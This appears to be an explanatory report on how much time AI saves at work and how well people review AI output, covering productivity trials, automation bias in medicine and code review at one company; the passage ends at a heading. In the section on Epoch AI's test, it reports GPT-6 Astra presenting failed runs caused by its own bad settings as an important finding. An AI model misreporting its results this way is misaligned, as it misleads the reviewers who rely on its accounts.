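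Cost is the main obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. But the case of the supermarket's analyst suggests there is often room to pay for it. Doubling the checking from six hours to twelve would bring each report to 22 hours of human work, still far below the original 40. Whether the supermarket would pay for the extra hours depends largely on how much of the cost of a bad report it would bear.

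## What studies of AI-assisted work show about output and time

All four views rely on assumptions about how much time AI saves, and researchers dispute those too. AI can write a report in two minutes, but the person who asked for it also has to write the instructions, wait, check the result and correct it. It is unclear how much time AI saves once these steps are counted.

That depends heavily on how long a check takes. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, a prompt takes 5 minutes and a check takes 10. If the AI's work is wrong, the worker discards it and does the task by hand. On average, AI then saves time unless it fails more than three times in four. If the check takes 40 minutes, AI saves time only if it fails less than one time in four. An expert who could do the task by hand in half an hour would lose time in that second case even if the AI never failed. (These numbers are invented.)

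### Novices in customer support

In the best-known early study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support workers while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare workers who had the tool with those who didn't yet. Workers with the tool resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The least experienced and least skilled workers gained the most, and fewer of the workers with the tool quit.

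Issues resolved per hour is a good measure for this question because the hour includes the time people spent reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones, so the 14% gain already accounts for that time. Checking probably took little time here, since a suggested reply is short. The assistant helped novices by finding relevant information and suggesting effective ways to respond, which experienced colleagues could often do unaided.

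A more recent experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba fits this explanation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) sorts customer service workers who had an AI assistant into five groups by performance. The weakest group followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, the next group 25%, and the two strongest groups 18%. Adjusting for other differences reduced the gap between the weakest and strongest from 21 to about 16 percentage points. Even the weakest workers passed over most suggestions, so they were still using their own judgement. These figures don't show that the weakest workers were right to follow the AI more often, since they may have been worse at spotting bad advice.

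Both studies concern tools that advise a person talking to a customer. Companies now also sell agents, such as ElevenLabs' insured voice agent, that hold the whole conversation. The early gains are therefore a poor guide to how many support workers an employer will want in 2026.

### Experts on familiar code

Skilled people doing familiar work had a very different experience in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

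The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown is less surprising given how well the developers knew their projects. They could do a lot quickly by hand, and mature projects often have strict standards, which make checking slower. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools.

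This trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced several times since. The gap between perceived and measured time still matters because many figures on time savings are self-reported. If office workers misjudge their speed as badly as these developers did, the time savings they reported in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey could be quite wrong.

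### Why METR's follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the trial's estimates in February and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
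| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Developers had become much less willing to work without AI. More declined to join the trial, because joining meant doing about half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

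Holding back tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two hours, so the whole list takes 55 hours instead of 100. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the researchers find a saving of 10% when the true figure is 45%. (The numbers are invented, but one participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand.)

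METR therefore thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than the estimates suggest, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Both of the later confidence intervals include zero, so those estimates would not clearly show a speedup even without the selection problem.

The refusals are some evidence that AI now saves a lot of time, since people turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing. But they don't prove it, because people can like a tool that doesn't make them faster, and one of the original developers hesitated to return because they liked using AI so much. The developers in the first trial were also wrong about their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

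Another problem with the trial, which will affect any study of this kind, was that the time spent on a task did not always measure the AI's value. Some developers now start an agent on one task and work on something else while they wait. If a developer runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, each task could count as 20 minutes or as an hour. Some also said they chose different tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it.

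### Output of a whole company

METR has since taken a different approach by looking at how fast a whole company gets its work done. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main conclusion is that AI capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

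A company's rate of progress already reflects the time its staff spend on prompting and checking, so this is the strongest sign so far that the gains from AI can outweigh that time. It is hard to reconcile with AI still slowing expert programmers down. However, outsiders can't check the reasoning very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. An AI company is also an unusually favourable place to use AI, because its staff know the tools better than almost anyone and much of their work is code, which a computer can partly test.

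Data from public code repositories cover more work but measure it more crudely. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 18,375 pull requests made with the help of AI agents with 95,759 written by people, all from Java projects. The typical agent-assisted request changed 93 lines of Java code, compared with 52 for the human ones. Developers merged the agent-assisted requests after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the human ones.

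This apparently enormous gain in speed is in the time between proposing a change and merging it, not in the time spent writing it. A short wait could mean that the change was easy to approve or that nobody looked at it closely. The typical project was also small and 1.3 years old, with three people contributing pull requests, so many of the developers may have been approving their own agents' work. The agents weren't assigned at random, and people may give them simpler changes. Counts of pull requests or lines show that output has grown, but not that its value has grown as much.

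### Whole projects without help

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do a whole freelance project alone, whereas the studies above are about people working with AI. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

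The AI gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then independently compare that version with the professional's and give one of three verdicts:

1. a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work
2. a reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does
3. the same as 2, and the AI's work is better overall

The automation rate is the share of projects whose majority verdict is a 2 or a 3, so an almost finished project gets no credit.

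| Date | AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last one comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise comes from better equipment. By July, each AI had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised its work until it improved.

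In 2025, many of the AI's failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of its deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one case, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the AI produced one that lasted eight seconds. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because AI agents could not check and fix their own work, especially when doing so required looking at a building or playing a game.

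The paper also reports that evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about as often, because both would reject nearly everything. AI now passes a large share of projects, so the verdicts require finer judgement, and the paper predicts that agreement will fall as the work gets more complex.

### What a 41% success rate saves

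A client doesn't know in advance which 41 projects in 100 will be good enough, so somebody has to check all 100. The evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, or 19 hours for 100 projects. If the 41 successful projects were of average length, they would replace nearly 1,200 hours of professional work. At the October 2025 success rate of 2.5%, checking 100 projects would have taken the same 19 hours, but the successful ones would have replaced only about 72 hours of work.

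Unlike a real client, the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version. Without one, checking would take longer and require knowing what good work looks like. But even at two hours per project, checking would take 200 hours, far less than the time saved. So on self-contained projects like these, the best AI should still bring a clear gain after checking, unless the bad work that slips through is very damaging.

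The cost of computing could take away some of the gain. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who spent all of that on each of 100 projects would pay $15,000 and get about 16 acceptable results, which freelancers would have produced for roughly $10,000. At a 41% success rate and the same budget, the acceptable work would be worth about $26,000. (The Center set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it, so the real costs were probably lower.)

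Companies can't simply hand the checking to another AI yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one of those projects, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, the judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right program. The automated judge did rank the AI systems in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them.

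The Index also leaves out a lot of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They included only projects with a clear brief, though writing the brief is often a substantial part of the job.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In a test closer to an ordinary office job, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got its own workspace, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt, with no help from people.

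In the first round, published in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because a manager would reject or send back every piece if an employee had submitted it. The unmet requirements also tended to be the harder ones.

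*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The two rounds found faults of several kinds, each of which leaves something for a person to do.

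| Fault | What a person still has to do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Choose a question worth studying | Direction |
| Settling for the first attempt | Set a higher standard and ask for another version | Direction and review |
| Mistaking a flaw in its own method for a discovery | Trace a surprising result back to its cause | Review |
| Missing the key findings or burying them in detail | Decide what the reader needs | Review |
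| Preferring its own work to better human work | Make the final choice between versions | Review |

The third fault is the most worrying for a reviewer. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up might have found this result interesting. To see the problem, they would have had to ask why so many answers were missing and check the settings.

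A cluttered chart is much easier to catch. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still put too much into one graphic, while a human designer made a simple one. Anyone can see the difference in seconds, but fixing it takes someone with design skill. So oversight time varies a lot even within one small organisation.

Epoch AI's staff wrote both the tasks and the standard, and 11 tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general. The test also excludes the most common way of using AI, in which a person gives feedback along the way. A model that works alone and fails with a score of 82% might still save its user most of a day. Hong and colleagues accept that such work can be useful, but somebody has to find and correct every mistake in it, and the score doesn't measure how long that takes.

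### Where judgement still comes from people

Other tests of AI research also found that AI was weak at choosing what to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what AI can do, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

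*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined whether AI models could independently invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is only one comparison with one successful human idea, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match.

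Newsroom America gives AI training as one reason for the pattern. Developers train AI partly by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can immediately check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right. This is harder when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such work is also expensive for people to check, so direction may stay with people partly because neither they nor AI get quick feedback on it.

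However, it isn't safe to base a career on catching any of these faults. Epoch AI had to drop one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as AI reaches the standard for each. Until then, if a model meets 95% of the requirements, somebody still has to find the other 5%, and an employer may need about as many people as before. Once the model reliably meets them all, there is little reason to keep checking.

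## Whether people catch the AI errors they are asked to catch

An employer who pays people to check AI's work assumes they will find most of its mistakes. The US health research agency AHRQ warns hospitals that this assumption doesn't always hold. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when people's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but many recent trials come from medicine.

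### Doctors and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half of the physicians got unaltered suggestions, while the other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

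Physicians given unaltered AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The averages probably understate the harm from a single bad suggestion, because half of the cases in the group with planted errors didn't contain one. If physicians in that group did as well on the error-free cases as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the cases with errors. Some of them may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

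The lower scores may be an effect of wrong information, whatever its source. Physicians who got the same bad suggestions from a colleague or an old textbook might have done just as badly, but the trial had no such group. It also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether partly wrong AI suggestions are worse than none.

This is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias. The objection matters less to an employer, because a reviewer is supposed to notice wrong information wherever it comes from, and these physicians often didn't. But if people trust colleagues and textbooks just as readily, teaching them to be suspicious of machines addresses only part of the problem.

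Doctors deferred even more in an earlier experiment. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
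|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment used no real AI, and users in a working hospital might stop trusting a tool that is wrong 12 times in 40.

Doctors have done better in other studies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI and infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale into their notes, which looked much like the notes of doctors who didn't have its help. That comparison doesn't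 measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers chose one of the tasks, a business problem, because GPT-4 could not do it reliably. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those who worked without AI. This experiment had the comparison group that the trial in Pakistan lacked, and it shows that bad AI advice can leave skilled people worse off than no advice.

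### What a reviewer adds when AI is better

In the experiments with the physicians in Pakistan, the radiologists and the consultants, the researchers made sure the advice was wrong fairly often. If AI is right more often than its reviewer, there is also a danger that the reviewer will change correct answers.

Microsoft's recent work on diagnosis shows how large the difference in ability can be. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for its system MAI-DxO in October 2026. Many earlier tests gave AI a neat summary of the patient and a list of possible answers, but MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its diagnosis as the results come in (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

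Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone. In practice, a general physician would send many such patients to a specialist. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

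Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses in 100 of the very hard cases. The AI would be wrong in 17. If the physician has a 36% chance of solving any case, whether or not the AI solves it, they would correctly diagnose about six of those 17 but misdiagnose about 53 of the 83 that the AI got right. If they overruled the AI at every disagreement, they would introduce about nine errors for each one they corrected.

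To be useful, the physician has to recognise which disagreements are the AI's fault, and that is a different skill from being right on average. A physician who could rarely solve such a case alone might still notice that the AI had used another patient's blood test, while an excellent diagnostician might overlook the same clue as the AI. Ryo, the biologist who checked agents' work on fruit flies, caught errors by knowing how flies walk, and didn't have to be better than the agents at programming. The physicians in Microsoft's comparison only made their own diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't show how good they would be as reviewers.

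The broadest evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

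The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

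Two later medical trials fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model made almost no difference to scores, though the model scored far higher by itself. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*), and this helped much more than access to a model did in the 2024 trial.

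| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |

The hotel and bird tasks come from one set of experiments with the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI, so comparing them involves unusually few confounders. In the last row, the difference between AI alone and physicians with AI wasn't statistically significant.

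Physicians in the 2024 trial had excellent advice but mostly failed to benefit from it, perhaps partly because they distrusted it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Doctors both follow bad advice and reject good advice, as anyone would who can't tell the two apart.

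These averages may be too pessimistic for office work. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled concern choices from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference from the decision tasks was statistically significant. But AI has improved greatly since 2023 and is now better than people at more tasks, and adding a person made results worse in tasks where the AI was better.

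People may still know things that AI doesn't. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* covers a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. The results are much less reliable when a person sees the AI's answer before deciding. Part of the difficulty seems to be how employers set up review, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

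### When review pays

Whether an employer should pay for review depends on more than the reviewer's skill. In the simplest case, it pays when

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose AI writes letters to an insurer's customers. 5% of the letters contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each one that gets through costs the insurer $400. Review then saves $12 a letter on average, so it is worth doing if the reviewer's time costs $10 a letter. With a better AI that makes errors in only 1% of letters, review saves $2.40 a letter, less than the reviewer's time costs, so the insurer drops it.

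The insurer may also send many more letters now that they cost so little.

| | Older AI, reviewed | Better AI, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Letters with errors | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 0 |
| Errors that reach customers | 20 | 100 |
| Damage from errors | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Damage and review per letter | $18 | $4 |

Five times as many errors reach customers, even though each letter is half as likely to contain one. The insurer's choice may still be reasonable, since its cost per letter has fallen by more than three quarters and the extra letters may be useful. But a regulator or consumer group that counts complaints would see a sharp rise. If the insurer bears only part of the damage, as in the earlier model of verification costs, it will drop the review even sooner.

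Under the formula, at an error rate of 5%, review is not worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors. Many of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment would have fallen below that. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed. Bainbridge's point about attention suggests that people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, in which case the formula overstates the value of review.

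The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the letters that were fine, at the same cost of $400 each. With the older AI, these mistakes cost an average of $7.60 a letter, so the net saving from review drops from $12 to $4.40 and no longer covers the reviewer's time. With the better AI, they cost $7.92 a letter while caught errors save only $2.40, so review loses money even if the reviewer's time is free. Such mistakes are one possible cause of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI was better than people.

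Review is easier to justify when errors are expensive. If 1% of letters contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors without spoiling any correct letters, a $10 check pays for itself when an error costs more than about $1,670. An insurer could therefore stop checking routine reminders and keep checking letters that refuse a large claim.

### Warnings and second opinions

Employers can also try to make reviewers better, and there is fairly good evidence that warnings about particular cases help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the suggestions. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a numerical rating with a traffic light for each suggestion. These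 physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone.

The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or almost as large as the harm from planted errors in the earlier trial. Because the physicians got both cues together, the trial can't show how much each one helped. The traffic light was based on average ratings from three other AI models of different families, so it won't help with an error that all the models share and might make that error more convincing.

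A traffic light could also make review worth its cost again. Suppose it marks one in ten of the insurer's letters, and these contain 60% of the better AI's errors. The error rate among the marked letters is then 6%, so checking one saves $14.40 on average, again assuming no spoiled letters. Out of 10,000 letters, the reviewer would read 1,000 and catch 36 of the 100 errors, whereas without the light the insurer would have no financial reason to review any letters.

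A second human reviewer is harder to justify on cost. After one reviewer has checked the older AI's letters, 2% still contain errors. A second reviewer who also catches 60% of the remaining errors saves $4.80 a letter but costs $10 in time, and saves less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The study of mixed groups suggests choosing a second reviewer who is likely to make different mistakes, such as a claims specialist after a lawyer.

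### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another common suggestion is that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, says that both physicians and laypeople defer to the AI more when they see its answer before making up their minds.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Seeing it first may have led them to defer to the AI, which would have raised their scores because the AI was usually right. Judging first should be most useful when the AI is often wrong, but the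 researchers didn't plant errors to test that.

Physicians who judged a case first and then saw the AI's analysis did do better than with no AI. After they saw the analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the physicians' answers also influenced the AI. When it received a physician's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. An employer who wants an independent second opinion should have the AI answer before it sees the person's view.

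The method also suits short cases better than long reports. These physicians took about ten or eleven minutes per case in either order. For a long report, forming an independent view could mean doing most of the analysis by hand, which would use up the time AI was supposed to save. A reviewer could instead write down a rough expectation before reading, such as whether sales should have gone up or down.

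### Sampling, feedback and accountability

Auditing a sample of the work catches few individual errors, but it can show that the error rate has risen. In a random sample of 200 of the insurer's 10,000 unreviewed letters, about two would contain an error, and the checker would probably find one. If an update raised the AI's error rate to 5%, about ten would, and the insurer would have good reason to investigate and bring back full review.

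Sampling can also teach reviewers which errors they miss. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which people saw the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that only ten included such feedback. People working with AI did about 0.12 standard deviations better than whichever of the two did better alone when they got feedback, and 0.17 worse when they didn't, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

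The contrast was larger where the AI explained its answers. The combination did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never finds out that it was wrong. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of the studies with feedback could explain the difference. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks without feedback. Employees who review the same system for months have far more chance to learn what errors it tends to make, provided somebody tells them when they were wrong.

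The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the AI showed its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

Employers can easily make reviewers accountable by requiring a signature. In a laboratory study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias if they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the evidence is old and comes from a simulated task, and a signature doesn't give reviewers more time or information. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were accountable to the court and still filed invented cases. Accountability can also lead reviewers to change too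 much if the insurer blames them for every error they miss but never counts the good letters they spoil.

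## Whether people still do the checking as AI output grows

When AI lets a company produce far more, its reviewers have to work faster, get help, or let some of the work through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what one company did. The company makes business software, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month.

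### How the company doubled its output

The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. He and colleagues obtained the usage logs and the records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output, then subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because the developers who took up AI early were already unusually productive.

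For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 25 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 25% and the colleagues' by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is about 14%. (These numbers are invented.)

Measured this way, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. It kept rising as developers used the tools more, and by April 2026 AI had raised it to an estimated 1.5 times its earlier level. The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, when the company reached its target. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it AI caused.

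A public target gives engineers a reason to split one change into several small ones, but that doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. This fits the slowdown that METR found among experienced developers working on mature projects.

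Conditions at the company were also close to ideal for AI, so most other companies should expect less success with it. The company's spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

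People also commented less often. They wrote a comment on 39% of pull requests before and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. Because the total tripled, the counts look quite different from the percentages. For every 100 pull requests before the push, there were about 310 at the end:

| What people did | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
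| Reviewed and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 99 |

People did more checking than before, but they checked a much smaller share of the work, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer with twice the work and no extra time would probably produce this pattern, but approving without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since a good change may not need any.

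Careful review didn't get faster either. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. Near the end of the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

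### Whether the missing review mattered

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers also didn't turn to bug fixes more than to new features in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. One explanation is that much of the human review had been unnecessary. People approved half of all pull requests without comment before the push, and the AI reviewers may have caught the simple mistakes that people used to catch.

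The other explanation is that the harm hasn't shown up yet. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, so the harm from skipping it may appear only when somebody has to repair code that nobody on the team has read. One possible warning sign in the data is that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests as a whole grew to 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no records of the bugs themselves, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

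The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about slow damage, because the company's heavy use of AI was less than a year old when the study ended. A company could test for slow damage by randomly sending some AI-approved changes to a human reviewer as well, then comparing how many incidents each group causes over the next year or two.

### Review in open-source AI projects

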